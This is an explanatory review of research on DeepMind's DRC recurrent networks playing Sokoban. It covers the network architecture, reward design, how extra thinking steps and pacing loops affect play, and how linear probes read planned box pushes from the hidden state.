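# Emergent planning in model-free recurrent agents trained on Sokoban

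## The game, the network and the question

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a marked square. AI researchers use it to test planning because one careless push can make a level unsolvable, even when the solution is still thirty moves away. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) trained a neural network called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, to play Sokoban from reward alone. The network had no description of the rules and no program for looking ahead, but its play looked planned. It solved 99% of ordinary levels not used in training, and it solved more of the difficult ones when given a few extra steps of computation before its first move.

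Researchers cannot tell from good play alone whether such a network plans, so later studies examined its internal workings. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, and Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, each trained their own DRC and read future moves from its internal state. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then traced the plan to individual weights. Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley, is an author of all three papers, so their agreement is slightly less independent than it would be between unconnected teams.

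### Sokoban and the Boxoban levels

In Sokoban, the player moves one square up, down, left or right. Walking into a box pushes it one square in the same direction if the square beyond has no wall or other box; otherwise neither the player nor the box moves. The player cannot pull boxes. Some squares are marked as targets, and the level ends when every target has a box on it.

Some pushes cannot be undone because the player cannot pull boxes. To push a box to the right, the player has to stand on its left. If a box is in a corner, with walls above it and to its left, it can never move again. The walls stop it from moving up or left, and they occupy the squares where the player would have to stand to push it down or right. The level is then lost unless that corner is a target. A box against a straight wall can slide along the wall but never move away from it, so it needs a target somewhere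 on that line. If two boxes are side by side against a wall, neither can move. The player can keep walking until time runs out, even when the level can no longer be solved.

Sokoban is PSPACE-complete on boards of unlimited size, a result Bush and colleagues cite from Joseph Culberson's 1997 work. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the puzzle.

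A network that learns from reward needs a great many levels, and DeepMind generated them with a program. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2018) published the collection as *boxoban levels*. Each level has four boxes and four targets on a 10×10 board whose edge is always wall, leaving an 8×8 playable area. The levels come in three grades of difficulty, and the easy ones, called unfiltered, come straight from the generator. For the medium set, Guez and colleagues used a small DRC that solved about 95% of the easy levels with its memory reset at every step. They kept only new levels that it failed to solve in ten attempts. For the hard set, they trained a larger DRC on a mixture of easy and medium levels until it solved around 85%. They then kept the first 3,332 levels from a separate medium collection that this network also failed to solve in ten attempts.

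"Difficult" therefore means difficult for a particular network. This matters for any result that depends on the medium levels, which were selected because a network with no memory from one move to the next failed to solve them. If a network that carries its computation forward does better on these levels, some of its advantage probably comes from that selection.

The unfiltered training set has 900,000 levels and the medium one has 450,000. Guez and colleagues report 100,000 levels in the unfiltered test set, while Taufeeque and colleagues report 1,000. A redistributed copy of the files, *Boxoban Sokoban levels*, has 100,000 levels in its validation folder and 1,000 in its test folder, so the two teams most likely mean different folders by "test set". Guez and colleagues' best agents solved 99% of unfiltered levels, 95% of medium levels and 80% of hard levels.

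### The reward

Taufeeque and colleagues used this reward:

- −0.1 for every step;
- +1 for pushing a box onto a target;
- −1 for pushing a box off a target;
- +10 for finishing the level.

Take a level that the agent solves in 30 steps, which is also the median solution length for the unfiltered training levels. If it never removes a box from a target, it collects 4 for the boxes and 10 for completion, and pays 3 for its steps:

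4 + 10 − 3 = 11.

Ten wasted steps would lower the return from 11 to 10. An agent that places no boxes and reaches the 120-step limit ends with −12. The paper's trained DRC(3,3) agent averaged 10.52 on the unfiltered test levels, about the return for a 35-step solution. On the medium validation levels, it averaged 4.52 and solved 76.6%.

The reward for placing a box on a target and the penalty for removing it cancel out. If all four boxes start off target, the box rewards and penalties in any solved level add up to 4, however often boxes were moved on and off targets. These detours lower the total reward only through the extra steps they take.

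The step penalty varies between papers. Guez and colleagues and Bush and colleagues both give −0.01, a tenth of the figure above, so the same 30-step solution returns 13.7. Idling then loses much less reward through the penalty, but it still lowers the value of the rewards it delays, because all three teams also discount the future by a factor of 0.97 per step. At the first move, the 10-point completion bonus on the thirtieth is weighted by 0.97 to the power 29, or about 0.41, so it is worth roughly 4 points.

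### Learning without a model

Model-free reinforcement learning trains a policy from reward alone, with no built-in or separately trained model of how the environment responds to actions. The policy here assigns a probability to each possible move. The DRC outputs this policy, called the actor, and a single number, called the critic, that estimates the discounted reward still to come.

Training compares that estimate with what happened. Write $x_{\le t}$ for the observations up to step t, $a_t$ for the move, $g_t$ for the return that followed, and $v_\theta$ for the critic's estimate. The policy's weights θ then change in the direction

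$$(g_t - v_\theta(x_{\le t}))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid x_{\le t}).$$

If the moves turned out better than the critic's estimate, the bracket is positive and the update makes the move more likely in that situation. If they turned out worse, the update makes the move less likely. The critic learns at the same time, so that its estimates keep up with the improving play.

All three teams used IMPALA, a distributed version of this method that runs many copies of the game in parallel and uses a correction called V-trace to account for the slightly out-of-date weights used in those copies. Taufeeque and colleagues ran 256 copies, each supplying 20 steps per update. A typical solution takes more than 20 steps, so the critic's estimate replaces the rewards after the twentieth step.

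This procedure does not train the network to predict the next board, and it supplies no labels for box positions, example solutions or list of legal moves. If the network contains something like a model of pushing, it developed because it helped the network earn reward.

MuZero, another DeepMind system, learns an explicit model of its environment and runs Monte Carlo tree search on that model before each move. The search tries out candidate moves inside the model, estimates how good the resulting positions are, passes those estimates back up the tree to the moves that led there, and uses the totals to choose a real move. Engineers wrote the search, while training supplied the model and the estimates. A DRC has no planning procedure written into its code, but it may still play better. Bush and colleagues cite a comparison by Stephen Chung and others in which DRC agents outperformed MuZero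 at Sokoban.

### Inside DRC(3,3)

DRC(D,N) stacks D recurrent layers and runs the stack N times for every move in the game, with each run called a tick. Most of the research concerns DRC(3,3), which has three layers and runs three ticks per move. The description below follows the version that Taufeeque and colleagues trained.

The network's encoder receives a 10×10 colour image in which each pixel is one square of the board and its colour shows what is there. Two convolutions turn this image into an encoding $e_t$. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the board and computes the same weighted sum around every square. The encoding has 32 numbers per square, which can also be viewed as 32 channels, each a 10×10 map.

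**The recurrent layers.** Each layer is a ConvLSTM. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network that keeps a cell state c from one pass to the next and regulates it with gates, which are factors that scale what goes in, what stays and what comes out. A ConvLSTM does the same on a grid, with convolutions in place of ordinary matrix products. For layer d at tick n, each of four quantities u ∈ {i, j, f, o} starts from a sum of the same form:

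$$z_u = W_{ue}^d * e_t + W_{uh_1}^d * h_{d-1}^n + W_{uh_2}^d * h_d^{n-1} + b_u^d$$

The star stands for convolution. So every layer reads the encoded board, the output of the layer below, and its own output from the tick before. Then

$$i = \tanh(z_i), \quad j = \sigma(z_j), \quad f = \sigma(z_f), \quad o = \tanh(z_o)$$

$$c_d^n = f \odot c_d^{n-1} + i \odot j, \qquad h_d^n = o \odot \tanh(c_d^n)$$

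where σ squeezes a number into the range 0 to 1, tanh into −1 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. In words: i is the new content, j sets how much of it enters, f sets how much of the old cell state remains, and o scales what leaves the layer as its output h. Guez and colleagues use σ for the output gate, as is usual. With tanh in its place the gate can also reverse the sign of what passes through.

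In their later paper, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced parts of the trained network with their average values at the first tick of each step. Replacing the forget gate f reduced performance by 2.7%, and replacing the old cell state reduced it by 21%. When they replaced i, j, o or h, the network could not solve any levels. The network therefore carries most of its information from move to move through h, the ordinary output, and much less through the cell state, which an LSTM has for that purpose.

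**Three layers by three ticks.** Within a tick the layers run in order, first to third. Then the stack runs again on the same encoded board, starting from the state it has just reached, and then once more:

$$s_t = f_\theta(f_\theta(f_\theta(s_{t-1}, e_t), e_t), e_t)$$

Here $s$ is the full set of cell states and outputs, and $f_\theta$ is one tick. With three layers and three ticks per move, the network performs nine layers of sequential computation per move. The three layers have different weights, but each layer uses the same weights at every tick, so extra ticks add computation without adding parameters. The state also carries over to the next move, so what the network has computed by move five is available at move six.

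**Feedback from top to bottom.** The first layer has no layer below it, so in place of a lower layer's output it receives the third layer's output from the previous tick, $h_0^n = h_3^{n-1}$. Guez and colleagues found that removing this connection made results more variable and slightly lowered the final score.

**Pool-and-inject.** The recurrent kernels are 3×3, so information travels one square per layer and at most nine squares per move. That is enough to cross the playable area in a straight line, but a route around walls can easily be longer. Pool-and-inject spreads information faster. It takes the average and the maximum of each channel over the whole board, combines the two, and copies the result to every square as an extra input at the next tick. The result can indicate that something is happening on the board, but not where. Networks without pool-and-inject learned more slowly at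 first but reached the same performance in the end.

**Policy and value.** After the ninth layer, the network flattens the third layer's output into a vector and feeds it to 256 hidden units, from which it computes a score for each move and the critic's estimate. The versions of Guez and Bush also pass the encoded board directly to this stage. The flattened vector has 10 × 10 × 32 = 3,200 entries, so this step alone uses 819,200 of the network's 1,285,125 parameters. The recurrent layers, where any planning would have to take place, have about 446,000. The original paper reports about two million parameters for its DRC(3,3), but its authors confirmed to Taufeeque and colleagues that some of the published counts were typographical errors and that the two networks are of comparable size.

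### Why the hidden state looks like the board

Each convolution in the recurrent stack outputs a grid the same size as its input and applies the same kernel at every square. An activation at row 4, column 7 therefore depends primarily on what is near row 4, column 7 of the board. The network could spread information about one square across distant positions, but nothing in the design encourages this. An extra channel with ones along the border and zeros inside marks the edge of the board.

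In the trained network, many channels are shifted a square or two from the true layout, and the offset differs from channel to channel. Taufeeque and colleagues estimate each offset by regression and correct for it before displaying the channel.

Guez and colleagues showed that the layout helps by replacing the ConvLSTMs with ordinary LSTMs of the same depth and number of ticks, which hold their state as a flat list of numbers. After a billion steps, this version solved 74% of unfiltered test levels, against 99% for DRC(3,3). A convolutional memory matches the structure of Sokoban, where a square's future depends on its neighbours. Guez and colleagues describe the DRC as having no special bias towards planning, and it has no built-in search tree, but Bush and colleagues concede that the design is particularly well suited to learning to plan in this kind of environment.

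### Three accounts of planning

The papers do not mean the same thing by planning, and some of their apparent disagreements come down to this.

Guez and colleagues define planning by behaviour. They expect a planning agent to generalise across a huge space of situations, learn from relatively little data, and do better with more time to think. They ignore the mechanism because of a thought experiment in which somebody trains a deep network to imitate a planning algorithm almost perfectly. A definition that required explicit look-ahead with a model would exclude that network, even though its decisions would show the same foresight. The DRC did well on their tests. With only 10,000 training levels, the gap between training and test performance was 6.5% for DRC(3,3) and 33.5% for the smaller DRC(1,1). Forcing the agent to idle at the start of a level also let it solve about 5% more medium levels.

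An agent might pass a behavioural test without planning. A large enough set of learned rules of thumb could generalise well, and could even benefit from extra ticks if the rules take several passes to settle. Bush and colleagues raise this objection, and therefore set conditions on what happens inside the agent. They say an agent plans if it forms plans and evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if these plans influence what it does. This follows the usual definition for agents like MuZero, except that the agent does not need an explicit world model as long as it *somehow* predicts the consequences of its actions. The definition covers only planning at the moment of decision, not the use of a model during training to improve a policy.

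Evaluation is the hardest condition to check because researchers can decode and edit a plan, but a judgement about a plan leaves no obvious trace. Bush and colleagues count avoiding or improving bad plans as evidence that the agent evaluates them. This is reasonable, though a network could drop a bad route for reasons that have little to do with predicting where it leads.

Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions. A network *causally represents* its plan if a simple model m, such as logistic regression, meets two requirements. First, given the network's present state $z_t$ and a future state of the game $s_k$, m must predict the action taken there, $a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k)$. Second, when somebody alters $z_t$, the agent's later actions must change as m predicts. The model must be simple because, in a deterministic game with an agent that always picks its top-scoring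 move, the present state fixes every future action, and a powerful enough decoder could work them all out by playing the game forward itself. A linear classifier (a probe) can't do that, so if it succeeds, the information was already explicit in the network's state.

Search also requires generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes, and selecting the one with the highest value. A network that marked one route per box by a fixed rule and then followed it would have a plan without searching. It would pass the test for a causally represented plan but fail Bush and colleagues' second condition. A network that kept two routes for a box, scored both and deleted the worse one would be searching.

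The later paper by Taufeeque and colleagues breaks search into four parts:

- a representation of states;
- a transition model, which gives the states reachable by each action;
- a heuristic, which picks the states to explore next;
- a value function, which decides between plans when the search ends.

MuZero has all four as separate components. A DRC's weights may perform the functions of some but not others, so each has to be checked separately.

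### Two trained agents

Most of the findings come from two networks with the same basic design. Both have 32 channels per layer and learned from the 900,000 unfiltered training levels, but their training differed in several ways.

| | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | DRC(3,3) | DRC(3,3), 1,285,125 parameters |
| Input | 8×8 grid; each square has one of seven symbols | 10×10 RGB image, one pixel per tile |
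| Outer wall | left out | included |
| Actions | four moves, or staying put | four moves |
| Reward per step | −0.01 | −0.1 |
| Training length | 250 million steps | 2.003 billion steps |
| Unseen unfiltered levels solved | 97.3% | 99.3% |

The odd training length in the last column comes from a rounding error. Taufeeque and colleagues wanted two billion steps, but their code needed a multiple of 5,120. The exact figure was 2,002,944,000, which the later paper rounds to two billion, eight times as many steps as Bush and colleagues used. The two agents' scores are still consistent. Taufeeque and colleagues' network solved 95.4% of unfiltered test levels after 100 million steps and 97.9% after 500 million, and Bush and colleagues report a score between these, 97.3%, after 250 million.

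One agent can stand still if it needs time, while the other can only choose moves, each with a penalty ten times as large. The input format, step penalty and amount of training are unlikely to have produced any internal structure that the two networks share.

In both cases the reward was used only during training and is not part of the network's input. If someone changed a trained agent's reward but not its weights, the agent would still push boxes onto targets. Suppose instead that the agent were trained further with a new reward, which rewarded boxes on plain floor and penalised boxes on targets. The targets would still appear in every image in the same colour, and the network would still need their locations to keep boxes off them. But the network learned about targets when they were the places where boxes had to go, and Taufeeque and colleagues think it pursues that goal by internal reasoning,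 which in their terms makes it a mesa-optimizer. Would the network keep a neutral record of where the targets are and use it for the new goal, or is what it learned about targets so tied to putting boxes on them that it would have to learn about them again?

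## What extra thinking time does to behaviour

The first evidence that a DRC plans came from watching it play. Earlier researchers had mostly given puzzle-solving agents either a model to search or a network shaped like a planning algorithm. Guez and colleagues wanted to know whether a general-purpose network could do as well. They ran three tests of behaviour, and later researchers have mostly followed up the one on thinking time, partly because the agent turned out to have an odd habit of walking in circles before it touches a box.

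### New levels

Guez and colleagues trained several kinds of network on the unfiltered levels and measured how many unseen levels each one solved, both early in training and after a billion steps.

| Network | Planning built into the design | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | none | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | none | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | none | 25% | 92% |
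| I2A | runs a learned model forward | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM(3,3) | none | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | tree of possible actions | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | repeated value updates | 12% | 56% |

A CNN is a plain stack of convolutions, and a ResNet is a deeper stack with shortcuts between layers. Neither carries information from one move to the next. I2A (Imagination-Augmented Agents) learns a model of the game, runs it 15 steps forward and passes the predictions to its policy. ATreeC arranges part of its network as a tree of actions two or three moves deep. VIN (Value Iteration Network) repeats an update that spreads estimated value across the grid.

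All three networks with built-in planning finished behind the plain CNN. If anything, the comparison favoured ATreeC and VIN, because Guez and colleagues averaged the five best runs from a search over settings for those networks, but five runs with fixed settings for the DRC. I2A may have faced a harder test than in its original evaluation, where it solved 90% of levels. That evaluation used freshly generated levels and a model trained in advance, while Guez and colleagues used a fixed set of levels and trained the model alongside the agent. VIN did well on a task that suits it, a 32×32 grid where the agent only has to walk around obstacles to a goal. It was far ahead of DRC(3,3) after the first million steps and reached 97% after ten million, against 99% for DRC(3,3).

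The DRC's lead in the table is weaker evidence of planning than it looks. The CNN solved 92% of the unseen levels, so a network that keeps no memory between moves can solve most unfiltered levels. Medium levels separate the networks better. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a ResNet with 3.07 million parameters, more than twice as many as their DRC. After two billion steps, the ResNet solved 59.4% of medium validation levels and the DRC solved 76.6%. The way DeepMind selected those levels probably explains some of the difference.

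Guez and colleagues also tested networks trained only on four boxes on boards of the same size with up to seven. DRC(3,3) lost 3.5% in performance and still solved more than 90% of the levels. The smaller DRC(1,1) lost 18.5%, and I2A's developers had reported a 34% loss in the same set-up. A network would be unlikely to do as well as DRC(3,3) if it had learned responses to particular four-box arrangements, but it might if it had learned good rules for handling one box at a time.

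### Fewer training levels

To test data efficiency, Guez and colleagues trained DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,1) on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 unfiltered levels and tested them all on the same unseen levels. The networks replayed the smaller collections many times, so the experiment limited the variety of levels but not the amount of play. DRC(3,3) generalised better in every case, most clearly with 10,000 levels, where its performance dropped by 6.5% on new levels, compared with 33.5% for DRC(1,1).

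Larger networks are usually expected to memorise more, so this result surprised the researchers. They also found that networks trained on only 1,000 levels did worse on their own training levels than networks trained on a greater variety did on theirs. They attribute this to large collections containing enough easy levels for the agent to start succeeding and work up to harder ones. An agent that never solves a level gets no completion bonus to learn from and has no solution to memorise.

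The small gap is hard to attribute to planning in particular. Guez and colleagues also trained both networks to imitate an expert's moves, without reinforcement learning. Both fitted the small training sets about equally well, but DRC(3,3) again generalised better. Guez and colleagues connect this with findings from ordinary supervised learning, where a network's design and the nature of its data can matter more than its size. DRC(3,3) does about three times as much computation per move as DRC(1,1), which may help it learn rules that carry over to new levels, whether or not those rules amount to planning.

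### More time before the first move

To test the effect of extra thinking time, Guez and colleagues took networks already trained on unfiltered levels and replaced up to ten of their first actions with ones that did nothing, so the board stayed the same while the recurrent layers kept running. Five networks each played the same 5,000 medium levels. The DRCs improved by about 5%, but an ordinary LSTM didn't improve, so recurrence alone doesn't guarantee the gain.

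Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the test with their own DRC(3,3). During these do-nothing steps, which they call thinking steps, the network receives the same observation again and the game ignores its chosen action. Six thinking steps raised success on medium validation levels by 4.7%. Each adds three ticks, so the network had run 18 ticks before it started its first real move. Their later paper reports the same 4.7% for a test that fed the first observation ten times. Six is probably the right number, because the earlier paper's breakdown of results at six steps gives almost exactly that gain.

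That breakdown also shows that thinking does not help on every level. With six thinking steps, the agent solved some levels that it had previously failed (6.87% of all levels) and failed some that it had previously solved (2.23%). The net gain is 4.64 percentage points, from about 76.6% to 81.3%. The agent solved roughly three in ten of the levels it had previously failed, but failed about 3% of those it had previously solved. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Adrià Garriga-Alonso first described the 5% as failed levels that the network could now solve, then corrected himself and explained that it was what remained after subtracting the losses.

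Among the levels the agent solved both with and without thinking steps, thinking usually left the total reward unchanged. It improved the reward on 18.98% of all levels and reduced it on 5.26%. Taufeeque and colleagues give an example of each. In one level, the agent walked back and forth several times before its first push when it had no thinking steps, but went straight to the right box when it had them. In another, thinking made the agent start with a box it should have left until later, and it had to walk back for the others.

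Extra thinking time helps only up to a point. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Pacing Outside the Box*, an earlier account of the same work, report that success rose up to six steps and then levelled off or declined slightly. The paper reports the slight drop beyond 16 steps. A conventional search program, by contrast, can use extra time to examine more positions. Guez and colleagues reported that a DRC(9,1) solved 80% of the hard levels in under 48 minutes, while Levin Tree Search, a conventional search program that used a small DRC to suggest moves, solved 94% in ten hours. Because the two programs had different amounts of time, the comparison doesn't show which is more efficient, but it does show that a longer search could solve many of the levels the DRC failed.

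The early plateau does not rule out a search inside the DRC. Training never rewarded the network for standing still for sixteen steps, and its state may drift during such a long wait. Still, the network behaves much more like a system that needs a little extra time to finish a short calculation than like one that can use any amount of time to play better.

### When the gain appears in training

Taufeeque and colleagues tracked how much eight thinking steps raised the success rate over the course of training. Most of the gain had appeared by 70 million steps of training, about 3.5% of the full run, and it grew a little more until 200 million. After that it held steady on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones.

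They speculate that the network learned better rules for when to take time on medium levels, so forced thinking helped less. The benefit may also have shrunk partly because fewer levels were left unsolved. Without thinking steps, the network solved 47.9% of medium levels after 100 million training steps and 76.6% after two billion, so the unsolved share fell from 52.1% to 23.4%. Even if extra time had solved the same fraction of those remaining levels throughout training, the gain would have shrunk.

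Bush and colleagues found the same early start in their separately trained agent. They saved a copy of the network every million training steps for the first 50 million and gave each copy five thinking steps on 1,000 medium levels. The benefit emerged within that period, around the time future moves became readable from the hidden state. According to an appendix, their measure counts newly solved levels without subtracting newly failed ones. Judging by the other agent's results, that could make the benefit look about 50% larger than the net gain.

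Levels that the DRC solved only with extra thinking steps tended to require more moves. Taufeeque and colleagues measured this by the length of each level's shortest solution, which they found with A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising position next. A* ranks each position by the number of moves made so far plus an estimate of the number remaining, which here was the total distance from each box to its nearest target.

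The number of positions A* had to explore poorly predicted how many thinking steps the DRC needed. If the network ran something like A* with a similar estimate of progress, it should have needed more steps on levels where A* explored more positions. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the DRC works differently. However, a search that estimates progress in another way could also explore different positions, so the result counts against a close copy of A* but is weak evidence about search in general.

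### Pushing the first box too early

Taufeeque and colleagues recorded when each box reached a target, looking separately at levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but failed without them. On these levels, the agent without thinking steps put its first box on a target about four steps too early, and much earlier than its average across all levels. With six thinking steps, it no longer made this mistake.

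In one of the paper's examples, an early push ruins the level. Without extra thinking time, the agent starts by pushing one box a single square to the right. When it later pushes a second box to its target, that box blocks the route a third box needs, and the level is lost. With extra thinking time, the agent places the second box first, which leaves room for the other two.

The proposed explanation is that the network starts with a greedy plan and needs time to replace it. Placing a box earns a point at once, while the bonus for finishing is many steps away and heavily discounted. If the agent acts before it has worked out the later pushes, it takes the nearby point and may make the level unsolvable. A few more ticks give it time to form the longer plan. Even without forced thinking, the first box reaches its target on average more than six steps into a level, so the network often has some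 time before a harmful push. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore think the extra steps both delay bad moves and let the network form a more complete solution.

*Pacing Outside the Box* also reports that, on levels the agent solved only with extra thinking steps, those steps made it place the first three boxes later and the fourth earlier. The delay is consistent with the explanation that the agent acts greedily when it has no extra time to think. The earlier fourth box is weaker evidence, since the levels were selected because the agent never placed all four boxes without the extra steps.

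Bush and colleagues built "Cutoff" levels, in which a box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. The agent starts one square away from the first box. The levels are designed so that if the agent pushes that box straight onto the target, it blocks the corridor and can never reach the other box. To solve the level, it has to push the first box aside, go in, and come back for it later.

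They drew 25 such levels with corridors of different lengths and produced eight rotated or reflected versions of each. The agent solved none of the 200 levels without thinking steps and the vast majority with them. This effect is much larger than the one on medium levels, as expected, because these levels all contain the same trap. It shows that the trained network could already work out the right first push but needed more time to do so before moving.

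### Walking in circles

Taufeeque and colleagues' agent had no action for standing still, but it often paced, walking in a loop back to the same square without moving any boxes. Each step reduced its reward by 0.1. The team counted 13,702 of these loops on medium validation levels, after merging overlapping ones. Most began in the first five steps of a level, when there is most left to work out and a careless push can do the most damage.

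They suggest that training encouraged the network to pace because pacing gives it more ticks before an irreversible move. In the AXRP interview, Garriga-Alonso described this as a strategy for deciding when a complicated level needs more time. A simpler explanation is that the agent wanders when it has not settled on a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues give a clear example of wandering in a level they built with two equally good routes. The agent made a loop that looks like a change of mind, taking three steps to the right and returning to the start before going left.

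Several experiments help to separate the two explanations, but one result fits both. When Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network six thinking steps at the start, about 75% of the loops in the first five steps of play disappeared. So loops and thinking steps can substitute for each other. Both explanations predict this because a network that has had time to settle its plan no longer needs more time and should no longer waver.

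In one experiment, researchers waited until the agent was about to start a loop of N steps and made it take N thinking steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, at least the next 30 steps were the same as those it had taken after walking the loop. Thirty steps is as long as a typical solution to an unfiltered level, so the match usually covers a large part of the game. *Pacing Outside the Box* reports that this kind of replacement removed 82.39% of the loops.

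This shows that the walking itself mattered little, and that the agent needed the time that passed during the loop, not the view from other squares. It does not show why the loop happened, because even an accidental loop returns the agent to the same square after N steps of computation, and N thinking steps do nearly the same. The decoded plan improves faster during loops than during other steps at similar points in a level. This fits the idea that the network uses the time, but does not show that training favoured loops for that reason.

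### When a loop is worth its cost

Whether training should favour pacing depends on the reward. A loop of four steps costs 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, and finishing a level earns 10. If Δp is the increase in the chance of finishing, and if we ignore discounting and all other rewards, the loop pays when

$$10\,\Delta p > 0.4, \quad \text{so} \quad \Delta p > 0.04.$$

Walking a loop is worthwhile if it raises the agent's chance of finishing the level by more than four percentage points. It can easily do so when a wrong first push would make the level unsolvable.

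The full reward makes the calculation less favourable. Each step of delay also shrinks later rewards by 3%, although finishing has the further benefit of ending the step penalty. Take a level that the agent would finish on its thirtieth step, or on its thirty-fourth after a loop, and suppose that a failed attempt runs to the 120-step limit. Leaving out the rewards for individual boxes, success is worth 5.38 more than failure without the loop and 4.76 more with it. If $p_0$ is the chance of finishing without the loop and $p_1$ the chance with it, the loop pays when

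$$p_1 > \frac{5.38}{4.76}\,p_0 \approx 1.13\,p_0.$$

An agent with a 30% chance of finishing a level must raise it to about 34% to justify a four-step loop, and one with a 75% chance must raise it to about 85%. An agent that is already 99% certain of finishing cannot gain enough to justify the loop. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their network on unfiltered levels, 99.3% of which it can now solve. If it paced on all of them, it would lose reward. Training could favour pacing only if the network did it mainly on levels where it was likely to go wrong. Some loops may also survive because they are too rare for training to have removed them.

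### A cheaper way to wait

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the incentive more directly by adding an action that does nothing. They trained versions of DRC(3,3) for 800 million steps with a penalty of 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1 for this action, using three training seeds for each setting. The penalty for moving stayed at 0.1. If the original agent paced to gain time, the new agents should have stood still instead when the penalty for doing so was lower.

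As the penalty for waiting fell, the agents waited more often, and the total number of steps they spent waiting or looping decreased only slightly. Taufeeque and colleagues excluded loops after the last box placement, because an agent in a level it can no longer solve tends to circle until time runs out. Some ordinary loops remained even when the penalty was lower, and the researchers regard a small share as accidental.

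This is the best evidence that pacing serves a purpose, since an agent that walked in circles only because it was undecided would have less reason to learn a separate waiting action in place of its loops. The constant total is harder to explain if agents carefully weigh the penalty for delay against its benefit. In the calculation above, halving the penalty halves the improvement needed to justify four steps of delay, from four percentage points to two, so agents that responded closely to the penalty should have delayed more. Taufeeque and colleagues expected no increase, because waiting is still penalised and the quickest solution still earns the most.

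The agents' overall performance complicates the comparison. Taufeeque and colleagues say it stayed similar, but the share of medium levels solved fell from 70% to 60%, a drop about twice as large as the gain from six thinking steps. The weaker agents may have needed a different amount of time and may have waited on different levels.

The smaller DRC(1,1) also paces, mostly at the start of levels, and over 60% of its loops disappear when it gets thinking steps. The figure for DRC(3,3) is 75%, so more of DRC(1,1)'s loops may be accidental. DRC(1,1) benefits from thinking time in general, but unlike DRC(3,3), it does not solve levels with longer and longer solutions as it gets more steps. How far ahead it can plan therefore seems limited, however long it waits.

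### Why behaviour cannot settle the question

All of these results fit an agent that plans, but they also fit Bush and colleagues' alternative, an agent with learned rules that take several ticks to apply. This alternative is easy to picture because detailed information in the DRC travels at most nine squares per move. Information about a box's position in a long, winding corridor may therefore need several moves to reach the entrance.

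Extra thinking time could help a network solve a level even if it never predicts the result of a push or compares two plans. Suppose the network had learned to mark corridors that lead to an unplaced box and to keep other boxes out of them. In a Cutoff level, the mark would start at the far box and spread towards the entrance tick by tick. If the agent had to move at once, the mark would not have reached the entrance, and the agent would block the corridor with the nearer box. If it had five or six thinking steps first, the mark would arrive in time, and the agent would push the box aside. Training could also teach the agent to walk in circles while the mark spread.

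Nobody has shown that the DRC uses this particular rule, but the rule would produce the greedy first push, the benefit from a few more steps, the plateau once the information had spread, and the pacing. It is also consistent with the LSTM gaining nothing from extra time, since a flat memory has no grid of squares for such a mark to spread across. An agent using this rule could pass Guez and colleagues' tests, but it would meet the later, stricter definitions of planning only if its state held future actions that guided what it did.

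## Reading future moves from the hidden state

The results on thinking time don't show whether the DRC's state contains the moves the agent will make later. Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. looked for those moves with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a labelled fact from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. Both teams predicted most of the agent's later box pushes this way and watched the predicted routes grow and change as the network ran.

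### How a linear probe works

Each layer of the DRC has a cell state with 32 numbers for every square of the board. To sort a square into one of five classes, a probe takes those 32 numbers, written as a vector g, and computes a score for each class k:

$$l_k = w_k^\top g$$

Here $w_k$ is a list of 32 weights, one for each number in g. The probe predicts the class with the highest score. To train the probe, researchers let the agent play, record the cell state at every square, and adjust the weights by logistic regression so that the correct class tends to score highest. The same weights apply to every square.

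Such a probe only adds up the 32 numbers, so it cannot trace a route around a wall by itself.

### Labelling a board by hand

Bush and colleagues had to guess which facts the network might plan with. They guessed that it would track individual squares, because what happens on a square in Sokoban depends on the squares next to it. They chose two concepts, each with the classes up, down, left, right and never. For each square, the box-direction concept gives the direction the agent will next push a box off it, or "never" if the agent won't do so again in the level. The agent-direction concept gives the direction of the agent's next move onto the square, or "never" if there won't be one.

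Take a board with two rows of four squares and a wall all around. The agent stands on the second square of row 1, with a box directly below it in row 2. The target is the last square of row 2. The agent moves left, down, right and right. Its third move pushes the box one square, and its fourth pushes the box onto the target. At the start of the level, the labels are:

| Square | Next push of a box off it | Agent's next move onto it | Agent's next move off it |
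|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1, first | never | left | down |
| Row 1, second (agent) | never | never | left |
| Row 2, first | never | down | right |
| Row 2, second (box) | right | right | right |
| Row 2, third | right | right | never |
| Row 2, fourth (target) | never | never | never |

The remaining two squares are "never" in every column.

The last column is there because the two teams label the agent's moves differently. Taufeeque and colleagues describe their concepts as the same as those of Bush and colleagues, but they label each square with the direction the agent takes *from* it. Both versions describe the same walk. They differ at its ends, and wherever the agent turns. Bush and colleagues tried the move-off version on their own network, and their 1×1 probes predicted it moderately less well. They had expected this, because the agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto that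 square. In the table, the box label and the move-onto label are the same on both squares where a push happens. (At one point their paper explains "left" as stepping onto a square *from* the left, which would be a move to the right. Elsewhere it uses the direction of movement, as the table does.)

Researchers can fill in these labels only after the agent has finished the level, since they depend on the moves it makes. The labels also change as it plays. Once the agent in the example has moved left, the first square of row 1 becomes "never" in the move-onto column, because the agent does not return to that square.

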